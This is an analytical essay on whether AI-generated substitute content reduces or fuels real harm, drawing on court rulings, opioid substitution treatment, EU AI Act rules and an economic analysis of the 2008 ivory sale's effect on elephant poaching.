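# Whether AI-generated substitutes reduce or fuel demand for real harm

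## Substitutes, bans and the choice an AI developer faces

The substitution argument is that a less harmful copy of a product can reduce harm by drawing buyers away from the original. People have made this argument about ivory, fur, rhinoceros horn, drugs and pornography, and, since image and text generators became widely available, about artificial intelligence (AI). In the AI version, the copy is substitute content, meaning generated text, images or video that could stand in for something real whose production or use harms people or animals. A developer practises permissive generation when it chooses to let its model produce such content on request. Whether that choice lowers or raises real harm is an empirical question that is hard to answer because most of the harm happens out of sight. People working on wildlife policy have debated the same question for decades and have gathered some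 unusually good data on it.

### The argument and the opposite fear

The US Supreme Court has stated the substitution argument briefly. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to images that only appeared to show minors, including computer-generated images made without any real child. The government defended the law partly by arguing that real and virtual images circulate together, so the virtual ones promote traffic in the real ones. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the Court in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002, text on FindLaw), found this "somewhat implausible". He reasoned that if virtual images were identical to illegal ones, the "indistinguishable substitutes" would drive the illegal ones from the market, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing real children when computer images would do.

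Congress had feared instead that virtual images would increase demand for real material. It warned in its findings that people with a sexual interest in children might use virtual images to "whet their own sexual appetites", and that more real material and more abuse would follow.

The Court struck the provisions down without establishing which prediction was right. It held that a mere tendency of speech to encourage crime is not a sufficient reason to ban it, and that holding does not depend on data about demand. Anyone who cites the case as evidence that substitutes work is relying on a judge's intuition. That intuition concerns producers, who lose their motive to commit a crime when a safe copy sells just as well. The argument for AI substitutes is usually about consumers, who supposedly stop looking once the copy has satisfied them. It further assumes that users do not care whether the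 thing is real, but often they do. *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (Hsiang and Sekar, 2016) points out that buyers pay extra for kosher meat or conflict-free diamonds that may be physically identical to the alternatives, because how a good was produced is part of what they want.

Four effects decide which prediction comes true in a given market.

- Displacement is the fall in real harm that occurs because users take the substitute instead.
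- Demand stimulation is a rise in demand for the real thing that the substitute causes, through new users, lost stigma or escalation.
- Laundering is passing the real, illegal thing off as the permitted substitute.
- Enforcement confusion is the loss of investigators' time and accuracy when copies and originals look alike, even if nobody intends to deceive.

Displacement is the only effect in the substitute's favour, and any one of the other effects can offset it on its own. Even a substitute that attracts no new users can leave police with a large number of files to check for real victims. Congress also considered this problem in 1996, when it found that better imaging would make it harder to prove that a picture showed an actual child.

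### Harm reduction and the opioid comparison

Defenders of permissive generation often call it harm reduction, which means accepting a less harmful form of an activity to lower the total harm. The familiar example is opioid substitution treatment, in which a person dependent on heroin or another opioid takes a prescribed, long-acting opioid, usually methadone or buprenorphine. The prescribed drug eases withdrawal, reduces craving and blocks the euphoric effect of other opioids.

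The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *New Zealand Practice Guidelines for Opioid Substitution Treatment 2025* (2025) show how tightly that prescription is controlled. A specialist service assesses the person, sets a starting dose and adjusts it until the person is stable. The guidelines recommend a maximum of 120 mg of methadone or 32 mg of buprenorphine, and a service that goes higher has to explain why to the country's Director of Mental Health. Patients may have to swallow their doses while a pharmacist watches, and those who take doses home can lose the privilege. Regular reviews and drug screening show whether a patient is still using other opioids. The guidelines separately address diversion, where the medicine reaches someone other than the patient. The ministry knows from services' records that 5,245 people received the treatment in the year to June 2023.

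The evidence that opioid agonist treatment saves lives is good, though less certain than advocates sometimes imply. A review of earlier reviews, *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons* (2020), reported pooled death rates per 1,000 person-years (equivalent to following 1,000 people for one year). The rate was 36.1 for people out of methadone treatment and 11.3 for people in it. For buprenorphine, the rates were 9.5 and 4.3. The reviewers rated the certainty of these figures as very low, and people who stay in treatment may well differ from those who leave in ways that also affect survival. The WHO (2026) still strongly recommends both drugs. Schwarz, Anzenberger and colleagues (2026) also start from the premise that treatment lowers the risk of death in their study of 26,031 Austrian patients, *Mortality and Causes of Death among Individuals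 in a National Opioid Agonist Treatment Cohort*.

The treatment is given to a known patient in measured doses, with follow-up. It also has a pharmacological effect that makes the original drug less rewarding, and images have no such effect. An image generator open to the public starts without any of these features. Its operator may not know who the user is, the user can request another image as soon as the last one arrives, and nobody checks what the user does afterward.

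Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, make this their main objection to applying the comparison to AI CSAM, meaning child sexual abuse material made or altered with AI. They argue that such material scales without limit and spreads easily, and that people use it in private settings that may enable harmful behaviour, whereas a clinic would constrain it. They allow that some carefully controlled synthetic material might help certain individuals avoid offending. They distinguish this material from AI CSAM, and it would neither depict real children nor be built from images of them. They ask for extraordinary evidence for the claim that AI CSAM itself is harmless or less harmful.

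The objection is strong against open access and weaker against a supervised programme, which nobody has yet built. A developer could verify accounts, cap the number of outputs or pay for follow-up research. Measuring how much harm the programme prevented would be harder, because a developer has no equivalent of the drug screens and death records that a methadone clinic can check.

### How a developer's choice differs from a legislator's

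A developer can refuse a request for substitute content, allow it, or allow it with limits or marks. Several developers publish rules that sort requests in roughly this way. Limits might restrict the subject, the realism, the volume or the class of user. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection among the safeguards a provider can build in. A provenance mark is a label, watermark or signed record that shows where an item or file came from. Marks involve a trade-off also found in wildlife markets. If anyone can tell a copy from the original, investigators won't confuse the two, but the copy may satisfy fewer of the people it is meant to draw away.

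A legislator's decision looks similar, but a law binds every supplier in the country and carries penalties. A developer's rule covers only its own model, and a user it turns away can try another. Ó Ciardha and colleagues stress that once someone has downloaded an open model, no central authority can restrict its use, and that users can remove built-in filters with minor changes to the code. This availability weakens the case for permission, although people sometimes conclude from it that refusal is pointless. If a user could easily have got the substitute elsewhere, the developer who supplies it does not displace any additional real harm.

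The First Amendment restrains the US government but does not oblige a private company to generate any image. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children at home, where the government conceded that the images depicted no actual child. The judges felt bound by Supreme Court precedents from 1969 and 2002 but said they had concerns about where those cases draw the lines. Charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor still stand. In *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026), a forensic mental health specialist in Britain, calls the ruling narrow by design and finds no real counterpart in the United Kingdom to the constitutional protection behind it. A company that makes and delivers images resembles a producer and distributor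 far more than a person with files at home, so the exception offers it little protection.

European Union law has already removed part of this choice. The new rules have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). According to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, an international network of hotlines that take reports of abuse material, the rules prohibit systems that a provider specifically intends for generating such material. They also prohibit systems that will foreseeably and reproducibly generate it without significant technical modification, if adequate safeguards are missing. A general-purpose image model therefore stays legal if its developer has adequate safeguards against this use. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's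 *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Since 2 December, providers whose generative systems were already on the EU market before August 2026 have also had to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format.

### Three kinds of output

The substitution argument applies more strongly to some kinds of model output than to others, and much confusion comes from switching between cases that should be considered separately.

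A murder in a short story has no real victim, and neither does a generated video that looks like staged cruelty to an animal. Making them hurts nobody, so any harm has to come from their effect on what people later do, buy or seek out. The balance between displacement and demand stimulation matters most for outputs like these. Still, a developer can permit the murder scene without a harm-reduction argument, because fiction has value of its own and readers rarely want it as a replacement for killing. The animal video is harder to defend on those grounds. If its only justification is that viewers would otherwise watch or commission the real thing, that justification depends on the evidence for displacement.

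Other outputs harm a real person directly. The clearest case is sexualised images of an identifiable person, which are not substitutes for harm because they harm the person depicted. The Brussels Times reported in *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) that users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X, had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, earlier that year. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that victims of such images describe humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their likeness, even when the material is entirely synthetic. A fall in some other harm would not undo this one. Kennedy drew a similar line in 2002, noting that altered pictures of real children "implicate the interests of real children", and left the ban on them alone.

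AI CSAM is a separate case because many countries prohibit it whatever its effect on demand. A developer that believed firmly in displacement would still break the law by supplying it. The material can also harm real children directly, because offenders use AI tools to make new images of known abuse victims and of children whose photographs they found on social media. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that LAION-5B, a widely used training dataset of about five billion captioned images, contained links to real abuse material, and that early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on data that included some of it.

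### Why wildlife markets are informative

CITES, the treaty that regulates international trade in endangered species, covers about 39,000 species, according to Scanlon, Barzdo and Iori. Listing a species in Appendix I effectively bans international commercial trade in it, while Appendix II allows trade under controls. A 1989 decision moved the African elephant to Appendix I from January 1990, after its numbers had fallen by almost half in a decade.

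The U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service's *CITES & Elephants* (2015) warns that the common phrase "global ban" on ivory can mislead. The CITES listing leaves domestic ivory markets to national law, allows hunting trophies across borders with the right papers, and exempts ivory acquired before the treaty covered the species. The elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe returned to Appendix II in 1997 and those of South Africa in 2000, with strict limits on ivory. CITES also permitted two one-off sales of stockpiled ivory, in 1999 and 2008.

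Legal and illegal ivory have therefore coexisted for most of the treaty's history, and the legal trade has helped conceal the illegal one. The *Elephant Related Trade Timeline*, published by the animal protection campaign group Humane Society International, cites an estimate that by 1988, when the trade was regulated but not yet banned, over 90 per cent of internationally traded ivory came from poached elephants.

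Economists call the legal trade in such a good a white market and the illegal trade a black market. How strongly one affects the other depends on price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity demanded or supplied when the price changes by one per cent. If the elasticity of demand is −0.5, a 10 per cent rise in price cuts the quantity demanded by about 5 per cent. A legal substitute that wins customers from poachers lowers the price of poached ivory, but poaching falls only to the extent that poachers respond to the lower price. Hsiang and Sekar describe the limiting case, in which poachers do not respond at all and legal sales displace no poaching.

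Ivory poaching is easier to measure than drug dealing or abuse because poachers take the tusks and leave the carcass. Drug dealers and abusers hide what they do, so researchers usually have to guess whether a legal alternative reduced it. CITES had no baseline for poaching when it allowed the 1999 ivory sale, and it then set up a programme called Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants to supply one. Field staff began recording carcasses in 2002, and the network grew to 79 sites in Africa and Asia. Its main index, PIKE, is the proportion of elephant carcasses found at a site that came from illegal killings. By the time of the 2008 sale, researchers had several years of figures to compare with later ones.

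No such record exists for the harms at stake in most substitute content. Police seizures and hotline reports rise when investigators search more as well as when offenders commit more crimes, and neither includes child abuse that nobody discovers.

Hsiang and Sekar caution that their ivory estimates cannot simply be applied to another good, because elasticities differ from market to market. Supply differs too. A one-off ivory sale releases a fixed stock, whereas an AI model can produce another copy at almost no cost. That unlimited supply could make displacement larger than it was for ivory, or it could put the copy in front of far more people who had never thought of wanting the original. Synthetic rhino horn is the closer parallel in this respect, because a manufacturer could keep producing it for as long as buyers wanted it.

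## How a substitute displaces the real thing, and what can cancel the gain

A cheap and plentiful copy reduces harm only if suppliers of the original end up producing less of it. Hsiang and Sekar worked out when that happens for ivory, using a simple model of two linked markets, one legal and one illegal. The model shows how strong the unwanted effects must be to cancel the gain, and which facts about buyers and sellers determine the outcome. But it depends on prices, so it is harder to apply to a file that anyone can copy for free.

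### Displacement on its own

When a black market is in balance, poachers supply exactly as much ivory as buyers want at the going price. If a government then sells 100 kg of legal ivory, and everyone who buys it would otherwise have bought poached ivory, demand in the black market falls by 100 kg at the old price. Poachers now have ivory they can't sell, so the price drops. Some poaching is no longer profitable, so poachers supply less. But the lower price also leads the remaining buyers to buy more poached ivory. The price stops falling when the drop in supply and the extra purchases add up to 100 kg.

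In an invented example, each one-unit fall in price leads poachers to offer 2 fewer units (a supply slope of 2) and buyers to want 1 more (a demand slope of −1). Each one-unit fall therefore narrows the gap between supply and demand by 3 units, so the price must fall by 33.3 to close a gap of 100. Poachers then supply 66.7 fewer units, and the remaining buyers buy 33.3 more.

One legal unit displaces a whole illegal unit only in two extreme cases, when poachers would stop poaching at the slightest fall in price or when buyers would want the same amount at any price. Hsiang and Sekar think both conditions are rare, so they expect 100 kg of legal ivory to displace less than 100 kg of illegal ivory.

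In *The Price Elasticity of African Elephant Poaching*, Do, Levchenko and colleagues (2018) used 4,873 ivory prices from 72 countries and carcass surveys to estimate how strongly poachers respond to price. Because poaching also affects the price, they used only the movements in ivory prices that followed the price of gold. Speculators hold both goods as stores of value, but the gold price does not affect how easy elephants are to find. They estimated a supply elasticity of 0.4, which means a 10 per cent fall in price would reduce poaching by about 4 per cent. They concluded that policies aimed at demand must lower it substantially to have much effect on poaching.

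The demand side is less certain. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) puts the elasticity of demand for illegal drugs at about −0.5. If ivory buyers responded the same way, which is only an assumption, 100 legal units would remove about 44 illegal ones (0.4 divided by 0.9).

These figures are also based on the assumption that many poachers and traders compete. If a few traders control the illegal supply, they might respond to a legal rival by cutting their prices and selling more to keep their customers, which would increase poaching.

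### The effects that work against it

So far the sale has changed neither what buyers want nor what it costs to break the law. Hsiang and Sekar drop both assumptions.

A legal sale can increase the amount of illegal ivory that people want at any given price. This is demand stimulation, which Hsiang and Sekar call the demand effect. Owning ivory may become more respectable, buyers may worry less about penalties, or they may buy the illegal version by mistake. Durable goods make this worse, because more people see a legal amulet the longer its owner wears it. Hsiang and Sekar's supply effect covers laundering and much of enforcement confusion. Legal goods make smuggled ones harder to detect, so smugglers face less risk of getting caught and offer more at any given price.

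With single letters in place of the paper's partial derivatives, their equation 4 is:

ΔQ = (−s + a × s − b × d) × L / (s − d)

- ΔQ is the change in the number of illegal units produced and sold.
- L is the number of legal units sold.
- s is the supply slope, the extra illegal units that sellers offer when the black-market price rises by one unit. It is positive.
- d is the demand slope, the change in the illegal units that buyers want when that price rises by one unit. It is negative.
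- a is the demand effect, the extra illegal units that buyers want, at an unchanged price, for each legal unit sold.
- b is the supply effect, the extra illegal units that sellers offer, at an unchanged price, for each legal unit sold.

In the first bracket, −s is displacement. The term a × s is how much extra demand raises the total, and −b × d is how much easier supply raises it (this term is positive because d is negative). Dividing by s − d accounts for the price settling at its new level.

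The table continues the invented example, with a supply slope of 2, a demand slope of −1 and 100 legal units.

| Demand effect (a) | Supply effect (b) | Change in black-market price | Change in illegal units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −33.3 | −66.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −30.0 | −20.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −20.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −16.7 | +6.7 |

In the second row, the first bracket is −2 + 1 + 0.4 = −0.6, and multiplying by 100/3 gives −20. The sale still helps, but its benefit is 70 per cent smaller. With a demand effect of 0.9, the bracket becomes positive and the sale does harm.

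The substitute's gain is fully cancelled when a + b × (−d/s) = 1, where a is the demand effect and b is the supply effect. In the example, the weight on the supply effect, −d/s, is 0.5, so a supply effect of 0.4 and a demand effect of 0.8 together cancel the gain. The weight is larger when poachers respond weakly to price, because the substitute then displaces less poaching and easier smuggling offsets a larger share of that reduction. With the supply elasticity of 0.4 that Do and colleagues found and the borrowed demand elasticity of −0.5, the weight rises to 1.25. A supply effect of 0.8 would then cancel the whole gain even if the substitute attracted no new buyers.

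Hsiang and Sekar did not estimate a and b separately. Theory does not determine whether the net change is positive or negative, so they used the carcass records to find out.

### Sale size and falling prices

L multiplies everything else in the equation, so selling more legal ivory changes the size of the result but not its sign. A sale of 1,000 units turns −20 into −200, and +6.7 into +67. In this model, a sale ten times the size of the 2008 ivory sale would have done ten times the damage, which contradicts some analysts' argument that the 2008 sale failed to slow poaching because it was too small.

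However, the model is linear, so in the model the thousandth legal unit affects stigma and smuggling exactly as much as the first. In reality, stigma might survive a small sale and collapse after a large one, or most of it might disappear with the first announcement, so the size of the sale could matter a great deal. The equation gives no reason to expect a bigger sale to succeed where a smaller one failed, but it can't rule that out.

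Prices are a poor guide to whether a sale has worked. The black-market price falls in every row of the table, including the last, where illegal sales rise. Displacement lowers the price because buyers leave, and easier smuggling lowers it because sellers' costs fall, so someone who sees only the price cannot tell which has happened. A steady price is also ambiguous. With a demand effect of 1.4 and a supply effect of 0.4, the price in the example would not change, but illegal sales would rise by 40 units. Only a rising price gives a clear answer. Extra demand must then have outweighed both forces pushing the price down, so illegal production must have risen too. Hsiang and Sekar criticise earlier authors for treating a price fall after legalisation as proof of displacement.

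### What other models assume

Many earlier models treated the legal and illegal versions as one good. *Elephants* (Kremer and Morcom, 1996) assumes that stored and poached goods sell at the same price, and focuses on what dealers expect. Dealers who think elephants will become scarce buy ivory now, which raises today's price and encourages the poaching that makes elephants scarce. A government could break this cycle by holding a large stockpile and credibly promising to sell it if the population fell too low. The promise alone might keep prices down. Kremer and Morcom knew that many conservationists feared legal sales would legitimise the trade, and they saw avoiding this as an advantage of stockpiling, but their equations don't include the legitimising effect.

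Becker and colleagues compared a drug ban with a legal, taxed market in which the government punishes only the producers who evade the tax. If punishment makes underground production more expensive than legal production, including the tax, legal firms drive the illegal ones out. They concluded that a tax could reduce drug use more than even an efficient ban could. That result depends on legal status having little effect on demand, and they conceded that the evidence on this was unclear. It is also hard to apply to substitutes, because Becker and colleagues were concerned with the harm from consuming a drug, whoever produced it. A harmless copy is useful because people choose it over the real thing, and taxing it would send some of them back to the original.

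Fischer (2004), in *The complex interactions of markets for endangered species products*, considers four arguments that models of this kind often left out. Law-abiding buyers may form a separate market, legal trade may reduce stigma, poachers may pass off their goods as legal, and legal sales may change the cost of illegal supply. Some of the results favour legal trade more than its opponents would expect. In a summary for the magazine Resources, *Can market incentives from limited, legalized trade in certain products help protect endangered species?*, Fischer explains that people who insist on certified ivory cannot bid up the price of poached ivory, because they won't buy it. If there are many of them, they buy the entire legal stock and the black market is unchanged. If there are fewer, some of the legal ivory goes to people who would otherwise have bought poached ivory, and the black-market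 price falls. Lower stigma makes law-abiding buyers willing to pay more, but this affects only the legal market.

Laundering removes that protection. Once poachers can sell into the legal market, demand from law-abiding buyers gives them a reason to kill elephants. Fischer's advice therefore depends on the buyers. It may be best to sell all the legal stock if law-abiding demand is low, to sell a limited amount if stigma is strong but fragile, and to keep the ban if law-abiding demand would be high. Unlike in Hsiang and Sekar's linear model, whether a sale helps can depend on its size. *Theoretical analysis of a simple permit system for selling synthetic wildlife goods* (Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes, 2021) also includes both a price effect and an opposing laundering effect.

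Japanese prices fit the idea of separate markets for legal and smuggled ivory. After the 1989 ban, legal ivory settled at about 60,000 yen per kilogram, while smuggled ivory cost 20,000 to 25,000 yen. Fischer warns against reading much into such figures, since five dealers dominated the legal market. A gap that wide would also create a strong incentive to launder smuggled ivory.

Fischer's stigma effect and Hsiang and Sekar's demand effect are easy to confuse, but the first makes law-abiding people want more of the legal product, while the second makes people willing to buy the illegal one. In both models, a new customer for a legal copy does harm only if the customer or their money reaches the illegal market, so a count of new users is not by itself evidence of demand stimulation.

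All these models assume that a lower price attracts buyers, but that assumption can fail. Midgette and Gore (2026) point out in *How illegal wildlife trade adheres to and defies conventional market behavior* that some people may want a wildlife product more because it is rare. Copies might make the original less appealing to these buyers if they cannot tell the two apart, but copies they can detect would leave its rarity intact.

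### When nobody pays for the content

Justice Kennedy's prediction about virtual images depended on offenders wanting to make money. His opinion, on FindLaw, described the ban on recordings of real abuse as deterring the crime "by removing the profit motive". The prediction therefore applies to an offender who produces material to sell, but not to one who would commit the abuse anyway.

If the supply slope in Hsiang and Sekar's equation is set to zero, displacement disappears. The demand effect disappears too, because producers who ignore the price will not respond to extra buyers either. This leaves only the supply effect, b × L, at full strength. In the invented example, 100 legal units with a supply effect of 0.4 would lead to 40 more illegal units and displace none. For harm that nobody commits for gain, the price model therefore includes no benefit from substitutes, and any cover they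 give to offenders counts in full.

Some harmful material is sold for money, so the price channel still exists. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite cases documented by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove abuse material from the internet, in which people sold AI CSAM ready-made or to order. These sales show that buyers will pay for synthetic material. They don't show whether the same buyers then spent less on recordings of real abuse, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues report concern that the tools are increasing demand for it. Financial gain also appears to be one of the main motives for making sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). The paper notes that attempts to cut off income from problematic online content have had limited effect because creators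 and platforms found other sources. This gives little reason to think producers are indifferent to money, since they worked to replace the lost income.

Becker and colleagues define the "full price" of a drug as the money price plus the inconvenience and possible punishment the user faces. Free material has a full price too, made up of the time it takes to find and the risk of prosecution. Users may switch to a lawful copy that appears on request because it may take less time to get and carry less legal risk. The rebound seen in the ivory market would be weaker here. When some ivory buyers leave, the price falls for the rest, but a video does not become easier to find when some viewers stop looking for it. Substitutes could therefore displace viewing more completely than they displace ivory purchases.

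A fall in viewing does not necessarily reduce production, however, because one recording can serve any number of viewers, whereas a tusk can supply only so many carvings. Someone who films cruelty to animals for an audience of 100,000 may not notice the loss of 1,000 viewers. Fewer viewings may still matter to a person who appears in a recording of real abuse, but they do not undo the abuse, and they prevent more of it only if producers respond to the size of their audience.

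The book trade offers some evidence on how nearly free copies compete for attention. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon, none of which disclosed whether it contained AI-generated text. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of titles with sales in a given quarter grew 19-fold, while unit sales grew about 7-fold. Some of this growth is an artefact, because the sample includes only books published since January 2023, but supply clearly grew faster than readership. Novels with more than 25 per cent of their text detected as AI-written made up 20 per cent of the books and 12 per cent of the sales. In the equation, L stands for units sold, so a developer that counted every generated image as a unit of displacement would overstate the benefit, just as counting titles would overstate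 the growth in book sales.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also found signs of displacement that did not depend on price. Kindle Unlimited subscribers can borrow books without paying for each one. Novels with no detected AI text had a larger share of sales than those with substantial AI text, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were available through the subscription. The study is observational, so something else about those genres may explain part of the difference. It also measures sales and revenue, not whether human authors wrote fewer books. The outcome that matters for substitute content is whether less real harm occurs, which corresponds to fewer books being written.

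Some people swap files instead of selling them. In *Ashcroft*, the government argued that virtual and real images were often exchanged in the same market. Copies that pass for real might make real files less valuable in these swaps, or they might bring in people who previously had nothing to offer. Both are guesses, and a model built on prices can't show which is right. Stigma also works differently here, because people view this material in private, whereas others can see an ivory amulet. But a well-known service that openly offered such material could signal acceptance to millions of people.

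Hsiang and Sekar's method of weighing gains against losses can be applied to free content by counting hours instead of units sold. Their price slopes do not apply, and their rule that size leaves the sign of the effect unchanged is doubtful because people's time is limited. In another invented example, suppose that 100 hours with generated material replace 60 hours with real material, but that people drawn in by the generated material then spend 30 hours on real material. Viewing of real material falls by 30 hours. If its producers are not motivated by viewer demand, they do as much harm as before, and they may do more if the generated material makes them harder to catch.

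## What the 2008 ivory sale did to elephant poaching

The 2008 ivory sale is the best-documented test of whether a legal supply lowers illegal production. Both sides of the debate agree that elephant poaching was higher in the years after the sale than in the years before. They disagree about whether poaching jumped in 2008 or had been rising since 2006, and about whether the sale contributed to the increase.

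### Two sales and a way to count carcasses

In 1999 Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe sold stockpiled ivory to Japan. Supporters expected the legal ivory to undercut poachers, and negotiators presented the sale as a reward for countries that had protected their elephants well. Without a baseline, nobody could measure the sale's effect on poaching. *Can elephants survive a continued ivory trade ban*, an opinion piece from Save the Elephants, argues that the sale did no damage because the ivory markets of China, Taiwan and Japan kept shrinking. It cites a 2003 survey by Martin and Stiles, who found that prices and the numbers of factories, craftsmen and shops had all dropped from their levels before the 1989 ban. But that comparison mostly captures the effect of the ban, so it can't isolate the effect of a sale ten years later.

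The carcass-monitoring programme that CITES set up afterward, known as MIKE, reports PIKE instead of a raw count of poached elephants, which would rise whenever rangers searched harder or the herd grew. Hsiang and Sekar show in two lines how PIKE avoids this problem:

- illegal carcasses found = population × chance of illegal killing × chance of finding a carcass
- all carcasses found = population × chance of death from any cause × chance of finding a carcass

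Dividing one line by the other cancels population and search effort, leaving the share of deaths that poachers caused. This works only if rangers are as likely to find a poached elephant as one that died naturally. PIKE also changes with natural deaths, so a drought that kills many elephants lowers it even if poachers kill as many as before.

The second sale took years to arrange. By 2007 CITES had cleared ivory from Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe for sale, with Japan as the only approved buyer. The CITES Standing Committee had refused to approve China in 2005 because so much smuggled ivory ended up there. It refused again in 2007 after a six-to-six vote, then accepted China in July 2008, following an inspection visit in March. At auctions that October and November, China bought 62 tonnes and Japan bought 45. Hsiang and Sekar cite a journalist's report that the two countries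 agreed not to bid against each other, which kept prices low. Japanese seal makers wanted medium-sized tusks, while Chinese carvers wanted large ones. The ivory reached Asia in early 2009. The two governments released it gradually to their home markets, and years later neither had sold its whole stock.

### The jump in the carcass records

Hsiang and Sekar treated the July 2008 announcement as an experiment. Their main sample contains 562 yearly PIKE values from 77 sites in 38 countries, covering 2003 to 2013. They compared each site only with itself, so that adding a dangerous site to the network could not be mistaken for a rise in poaching. They fitted one straight line to the values before 2008 and another to those from 2008 onward, then measured the gap between the lines at 2008.

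Average PIKE was 0.34 before 2008 and 0.50 afterward. The trend before 2008 was almost flat, and most of the increase was a sudden jump of 0.13. PIKE also rose a little faster after the sale, but that change in trend was too small to distinguish from chance.

The size of the jump depends somewhat on the data and model used. An estimate is usually called statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

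| Data or model | Jump in PIKE | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, 2003–2013 | 0.129 | 0.054 |
| No trend over time | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| Separate trends for each site | 0.143 | 0.057 |
| 2002 included | 0.098 | 0.049 |
| 2005–2010 only | 0.113 | 0.076 |
| 2006–2009 only | 0.148 | 0.117 |
| African sites only | 0.140 | 0.062 |
| Asian sites only | 0.130 | 0.120 |

The estimates stay in a fairly narrow range, but those that use only the years closest to the sale are too imprecise to establish that poaching jumped. Hsiang and Sekar left out 2002 because most of the sites reporting that year had started late, and including it makes the estimated jump smaller.

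A rise in PIKE from 0.34 to 0.47 is a 38 per cent increase in the index, but it implies a larger increase in poaching. Poached elephants appear in both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the index understates the change. To recover the number of poached elephants, Hsiang and Sekar rearranged the definition:

poached carcasses = PIKE × other carcasses / (1 − PIKE)

In 2007, rangers found an average of 13.57 elephants per site that had died naturally or been killed legally. With a PIKE (the proportion of carcasses that were illegally killed) of 0.34, that implies 0.34 × 13.57 / 0.66 = 6.99 poached elephants per site. In 2008, there were 13.09 such other carcasses per site, and a PIKE of 0.47 implies 0.47 × 13.09 / 0.53 = 11.61 poached elephants. Dividing 11.61 by 6.99 gives 1.66, a rise of 66 per cent. The rise would have been 72 per cent if the researchers had kept the number of other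 deaths at 13.57, but they chose the lower figure.

The 66 per cent figure is often quoted without its large margin of error. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the jump in PIKE runs from about 0.02 to 0.24, which by the same conversion is a rise in poaching of roughly 10 to 160 per cent. When Hsiang and Sekar modelled the number of poached carcasses directly, they estimated increases of 44 to 53 per cent.

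More poaching should lead to more smuggling, so they also looked at ivory seizures. They expected these to rise from 2009, because tusks take time to travel. A fake tusk that a journalist planted in the Central African Republic with a GPS tracker inside covered 592 miles in 53 days. The average African country made 4.8 seizures a year before the sale and 8.4 a year after it. Allowing for the trend, the increase was 3.4 seizures a year, or about 71 per cent. Worldwide, the weight of ivory seized per country roughly doubled, from 275 kg to 587 kg a year.

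Hsiang and Sekar acknowledge that the seizure figures are weaker evidence than the carcasses. Seizures also rise when customs officers search more. China's reported seizures increased by 475 a year, but in 2009 China had started counting small personal items it previously left out. The timing also matches only roughly. Carbon dating of ivory from 14 seizures found an average lag of 19 months between an elephant's death and the seizure of its tusks, so most tusks from extra elephants killed in late 2008 should have been seized in 2010.

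The timing of the poaching jump is also harder to explain if the announcement caused it. The announcement came halfway through 2008, but the public carcass data are annual. Hsiang and Sekar asked CITES for monthly figures, and CITES refused because of its agreements with the countries that collect them. If poaching rose only after July, PIKE must have been about 0.60 in the second half of the year to raise the annual figure by 0.13, well above the average of 0.50 for the period after the sale. The problem is smaller if dealers had already guessed the outcome from the March inspection, which Hsiang and Sekar accept as possible.

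The legal ivory also did not reach Asia until 2009, so in 2008 no one could have hidden smuggled tusks among it or seen a neighbour wearing it. Any effect the sale had that year must have come from people expecting a better market for illegal ivory, as Hsiang and Sekar themselves conclude. The 2008 jump in poaching is therefore not direct evidence that the sale made laundering easier or reduced the stigma of buying ivory.

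### Other things that happened in 2008

A sudden drop in natural deaths would have raised PIKE without any extra poaching, but Hsiang and Sekar found that natural deaths rose slightly after the sale. If anything, this rise would have hidden part of an increase in poaching.

The global financial crisis is a more serious rival explanation. It could have led Chinese investors to buy ivory as a safe store of value, or left poor people near elephant ranges with fewer alternatives to poaching. To test the investment explanation, Hsiang and Sekar looked at Chinese sales of jewellery, gold and diamonds, and found no jump in 2008. To test the poverty explanation, they looked at the poaching of rhinos in four countries and of leopards and tigers in India, and again found no jump in 2008. Rhino poaching later rose steeply, from 2009 in Kenya, 2010 in South Africa and 2012 in India. The poaching records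 for rhinos, leopards and tigers are much poorer than the elephant data, and only Nepal's rhino figures include natural deaths.

The technical advisory group that reviews CITES's elephant monitoring was unconvinced that the 2008 sale increased poaching. In CITES's *A statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016), it argued that two events in the same year need not be cause and effect. It listed other possible explanations, including the financial crisis, a fall in shipping costs, and similar trends in the trade in gold, luxury watches and semi-precious stones. (ETIS is the Elephant Trade Information System, which records seizures.) The group also pointed to the rise in rhino poaching, which occurred without any legal sale of horn, and to a nine-year moratorium on further ivory sales that began with the 2008 sale. Even if the sale had an effect, the group thought it was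 probably one cause among several.

Hsiang and Sekar (2016) answered these points in *Evidence should be used in global management of endangered species*. According to the study that the group had cited on shipping, costs were unusually high in 2008 and fell in 2009, a year too late to explain the increase in poaching. One of the group's sources on luxury goods was the same report Hsiang and Sekar had used for their jewellery, gold and diamond figures. They added that they had described the sale as the trigger for the sudden increase in poaching and had never called it the only cause.

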